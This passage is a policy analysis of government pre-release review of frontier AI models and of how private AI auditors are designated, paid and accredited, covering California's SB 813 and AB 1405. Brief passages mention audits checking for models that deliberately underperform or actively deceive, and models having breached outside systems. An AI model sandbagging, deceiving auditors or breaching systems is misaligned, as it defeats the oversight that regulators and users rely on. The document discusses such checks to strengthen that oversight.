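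In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) draws the opposite lesson. He argues that the government already has a veto in practice and that Congress should replace it with compulsory review under known rules. Unsafe models would not reach the public, trusted defenders would get access first, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit. Sexton recognises that giving the executive branch this power could lead to more interference like the Fable ban. He also considers private auditors licensed by the government.

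Some of the strongest support for a statute comes from Anthropic, the target of the ban, which said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating AI developers as entities and once advised the Trump administration, told Fortune that the United States already had an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. ARI called it a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a release.

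The worst feature of the June ban was that Anthropic had to stop selling a product without knowing what would satisfy the government. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address this, but they would not enable the government to test models well. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

### When the evaluator misses the deadline

In early June, OpenAI proposed its own federal law, which would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model "without penalty". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines this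 clause in detail.

A deadline prevents CAISI from delaying a model indefinitely without ever having to defend a refusal. But if a model is released automatically when the deadline passes, the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan points out that the public might not get the protection of an evaluation that developers are required to undergo, since the model could go on sale before the tests were finished.

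Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, a completed evaluation finds it 80% of the time, and developers fix whatever CAISI finds. If CAISI always finished on time, 2% of all models would reach the public with a serious flaw. But strange results take longer to investigate. If CAISI finished 80% of its evaluations of sound models on time but only 40% of those of flawed ones, it would meet

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%

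of its deadlines. It would catch only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the flawed models, and 6.8% of all models would reach the public with a flaw. An agency that met three-quarters of its deadlines would have lost more than half the value of its reviews.

Automatic release also weakens the other pressures on a developer. Under OpenAI's plan, a company that disagreed with CAISI would have to publish the findings and its response, and could be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this could work for most risks, though neither measure can undo a catastrophe. If the evaluation is unfinished at release, there may be no findings to publish. A company expecting a bad result would also have less reason to answer CAISI's questions quickly. The law could pause the deadline while the agency waits for an answer.

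The EU's exemption for high-risk systems also treats silence as consent, but only after a public authority has concluded that the system meets the law's requirements. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer might be the only party to have reached a conclusion about the system.

Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. As a compromise, if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could give trusted partners early access during one fixed extension and release the model to the public when it ended. This would limit the damage from a missed flaw without letting the agency block a model by delaying. Anthropic's plan, published shortly after OpenAI's, goes further and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

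Under the June order, the government has access to a system for at most 30 days, after which the developer may release it whether or not the testers have finished.

### The developer's record in these decisions

Formally, a developer's track record has no role under the order. A model is covered because of what it can do, and Section 3 does not shorten or lengthen the review based on a company's history.

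One company's model affected how the government treated another's. A source told Axios that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. This is a sensible use of a reference product, because models with similar abilities warrant similar care, whoever made them.

A developer's good record with one part of the government is of little use if another part makes the decision without consulting the first. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, and government testers had helped probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation did not protect the company. According to Sexton, the officials whom Amazon alerted had not been involved in the earlier evaluations.

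Sexton also asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. As evidence of unequal treatment, he notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities but was not banned. Anthropic's tests support the comparison for the tasks in Amazon's report, but officials may not have received a similar warning about GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 is not directly comparable either, because OpenAI had been briefing the government before launch, while Anthropic's models were already in use. The evidence does not establish favouritism, but the government explained so little that the suspicion is hard to dispel.

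Anthropic's promises counted for more than its past conduct in ending the ban. Lutnick told Anthropic that he was lifting the controls on Fable after it agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments resemble a drug company's post-market obligations but are less specific about what would count as a breach. In his letter of 26 June on Mythos, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

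He was also relying on an incomplete record, since Anthropic had not yet disclosed its models' breaches of outside systems.

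## Independent verifiers of AI and how they earn recognition

Private auditors could do some of the testing that CAISI lacks the staff for, but they are new too. A verifier that has examined only a few AI systems has little track record of its own, so someone has to decide whether to trust its findings. California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026.

### From legal shield to voluntary scheme

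SB 813, the more ambitious of the two, was originally much stronger. The March 2025 version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

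The bill's immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, which required them to show heightened care. The committee's staff objected that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The checks on verifiers were also weak. Each applicant would have written its own plan, which the Attorney General could not modify, and audited its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, including itself. Victims could have lost their claims because of a mistaken certificate, even if the verifier had never certified anything before.

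CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how legislators removed the shield in stages. They first replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so an injured person could still win by proving otherwise. They then dropped the presumption and gave a new state commission the job of designating verifiers. Finally, they replaced the commission with the existing Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a voluntary framework.

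Under the final law, no developer has to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This protects victims much better than the first version did, but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

The legislators also changed the definition of an audit. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether a system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements in state law. The final version defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with that law, which is closer to the appraisals of organisations that the FDA tried in its precertification pilot.

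### How a verifier gains and loses its status

The agency must publish its requirements for applicants by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

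The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover failure to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence.

The 2025 version would also have let the Attorney General revoke a designation if a certified product caused significant harm. Applied strictly, this would have removed good verifiers along with bad ones. If each product a verifier approves has a 2% chance of causing such harm, a verifier with 50 approved products has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of approving at least one that does. A better test would compare a verifier's failure rate with those of others doing similar work. But the final law requires verifiers to report annually on their methods, funding and governance, without requiring them to report how many systems they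 approved or what happened to those systems.

The law does not provide for provisional designation. It sets no expiry date for designations, which would have lasted three years under the 2025 version. The agency might be able to write stages into its criteria, but the statute does not require it to. A new organisation would therefore have to convince the agency based on its staff and proposed methods, and could then keep its status indefinitely unless the agency found grounds to remove it.

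Connecticut has come closer to a trial period. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a law passed there in May 2026 created a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois has done more to create demand for verifiers, by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, but it has done less to recognize them. Its law requires the auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers but names no authority to designate them.

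### The auditor registry

California's second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Designation under SB 813 is optional and serves as an extra mark of expertise.

To register, an auditor describes its services, lists any certifications it holds, and supplies an operating procedure that gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, but it doesn't have to pass a test. It must stay independent of its clients. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban to 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage auditors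 from favoring a client they hoped to work for.

The public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

The law is easier on licensed accountants and accounting firms, which count as meeting its requirements on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. An accountant's licence is good evidence of training in independence and record-keeping, but little evidence of skill at finding flaws in an AI model. The profession's rules do require members to be competent for the work they accept, so much depends on how strictly the board applies those rules to AI.

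The California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because auditors had no objective standards, and warned that it would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The Chamber is right that clients will learn little about an auditor's quality from a registration number. But a registry lets them identify auditors and complain about them, which is useful even before standards exist. The state agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

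### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much the auditor could see, and a client told only that a system passed can't tell a brief check from a deep one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can use | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
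| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; the company's written statements | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; incident records; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
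| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, to detect active deception | Not yet |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities and makes limited attempts to get around the safeguards. At AAL-2, it also repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for models that deliberately underperform, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues think that audits of frontier AI should start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced developers should soon move up to AAL-2.

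The levels describe the auditor's confidence, which is separate from the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The first two levels can uncover honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud.

A developer with little evidence could enter at AAL-1, since the auditor produces much of the evidence by testing the system. The weak point is that the auditor also relies on the company's statements about training and management, and a new company has no record to show how reliable its statements are. At AAL-2 the auditor would look at past incidents, but a new company may have had too few to reveal much. On the other hand, an auditor has far less to examine at a company with one model than at one with dozens.

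Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the system. A newcomer's AAL-1 result would then resemble a provisional certificate, which the company would have to keep current through further checks.

### Should a finding cover the company or one use?

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a company's main product and miss a riskier version that the company built for one customer or uses internally. Adding a tool or changing a filter later could make the approved version behave differently. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent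 that takes long chains of actions.

The security example from Brundage and colleagues is the hardest to answer with product tests. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's parameters carelessly. A thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen, and they suspect many more cases. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, also supports their argument.

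Kalkar and colleagues argue that each finding should apply to a defined service or decision process rather than to "an AI developer, model family, or product brand in the abstract". The evaluation record would specify the version, permitted uses, users and operating environment, and what the evaluator had left out. A new version would need another review, and a finding would not automatically carry over to a different workplace, country or group of users.

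Kalkar and colleagues argue that risk depends on how people use a system. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, but only the screening may need an independent evaluation. A test of the model alone would not show whether managers overrule its mistakes or whether rejected applicants can appeal. They also object that current proposals concentrate on catastrophes and neglect more common harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

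Evaluating each use separately could require a lot of work. Suppose 200 products use one model, and ten of them are risky enough to need independent evaluation. If the developer releases a new version every two months, which Kalkar and colleagues give as roughly the average for leading laboratories, verifiers would have to do 60 evaluations a year for that model alone. They could reuse much of the previous evaluation when little has changed, but someone would first have to check how much has changed.

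Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a good result for one product as representative of the company, and Kalkar and colleagues would forbid that inference. The two proposals differ on whether a finding about a company as a whole is worth issuing. Such a finding is worth issuing for theft, sabotage and the internal use of unreleased models, because these risks are not tied to any one use. But a good report on the developer does not answer most of the important questions about a hiring tool or a classroom tutor.

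A regulator could therefore let company-level findings count against a product but not in its favour. If a developer stores its models insecurely, every customer has reason to worry, whatever the tests of a particular service show. But even if the developer's security is excellent, a hiring tool it sells still needs its own evaluation.

The two approaches also deal differently with missing evidence. Under the AALs, a developer with little evidence could get a finding with limited assurance. Kalkar and colleagues would let a verifier report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Both outcomes reflect the evidence more accurately than a pass or fail, but "insufficient evidence" is safer for a buyer who might overlook the assurance level on a certificate.

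### Verifiers without records

Some verifiers have started work before being officially designated. BSI, a British certification company, has offered pilot assessments of biometric AI in this way. A developer can use a pilot to find problems early, but only a designated body can issue the certificate that the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems. BSI's long experience of certifying other products is evidence that it can run an orderly assessment, but not that its methods can find faults in AI.

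METR has more direct experience of frontier models, but OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The report was unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the payment softened it. Still, METR depended on OpenAI for part of its resources, and a less established verifier might find it harder to publish a critical report about a company it hoped to work with again.

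Many of the people proposing rules for verifiers have an interest in the outcome, because the field is small and those who know enough to write the rules are often those the rules would apply to. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or other products, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Two of Kalkar's co-authors organise a project that develops the kind of real-world testing their paper recommends.

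Developers are choosing their own verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access, and that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture. Disputes soon arose over what the evaluators could publish.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also relies on companies to arrange their own scrutiny. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord has no legal force. California need not publish its criteria for verifiers until 2028, so any auditor appointed before then will probably lack the state's recognition. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation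 will undermine independent verification. It could still help by bringing auditors into companies that would otherwise have none, provided those auditors can publish bad results.

### Who pays the verifier

Kalkar and colleagues draw their main warning from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency did not give a security the top rating, the bank could go to another.

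A developer that shops around for a verifier can get a false pass even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a flawed system has a 20% chance of passing an audit by any one verifier, and the verifiers' errors are independent. A developer that hires three verifiers and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting a pass. SB 813's ban on payment that depends on the result would not prevent this, because the developer would pay all three in full whatever they found.

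Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would not let companies choose their verifiers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would select the verifiers and pay them at agreed stages of the work. A company could object to a verifier because of a conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement.

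Compulsory fees have precedents. Drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews, and companies listed on US stock exchanges fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

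A common fund would make verifiers depend on its administrator instead of the companies. That is an improvement because the administrator does not profit from a favourable finding, but the administrator could still prefer a few familiar firms. Kalkar and colleagues propose rotating assignments among qualified bidders and reserving grants for new entrants. Their plan needs legislation, and SB 813 does not create such a fund.

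### Accreditation and a first record

Verifiers also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke accreditation. Certificates would come in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each designation to a category of work, so a verifier approved for classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking abilities. Their oversight body would review a random sample of each verifier's evaluations, as well as high-stakes ones and those that attracted complaints.

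An accreditor needs criteria, but Kalkar and colleagues concede that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. They suggest starting with what an accreditor can check now, such as expertise and quality control, and adding validated test methods as researchers develop them. This is a reasonable answer to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that recognition is premature, but early designations would be based on credentials and procedures, with little evidence that the verifier finds the flaws it should.

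Kalkar and colleagues propose a partial remedy from forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests on samples whose correct answers the organisers know. They would mix such tests into routine work where possible, so that evaluators could not tell which cases were real. If an accreditor gave a new verifier 20 systems with planted flaws and the verifier found all 20, the accreditor could be 95% confident that the verifier misses fewer than 14% of flaws of that kind (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The verifier would gain a useful record in months, without waiting for approved systems to fail in public. The result would not extend to kinds of flaws that the accreditor had not thought to plant.
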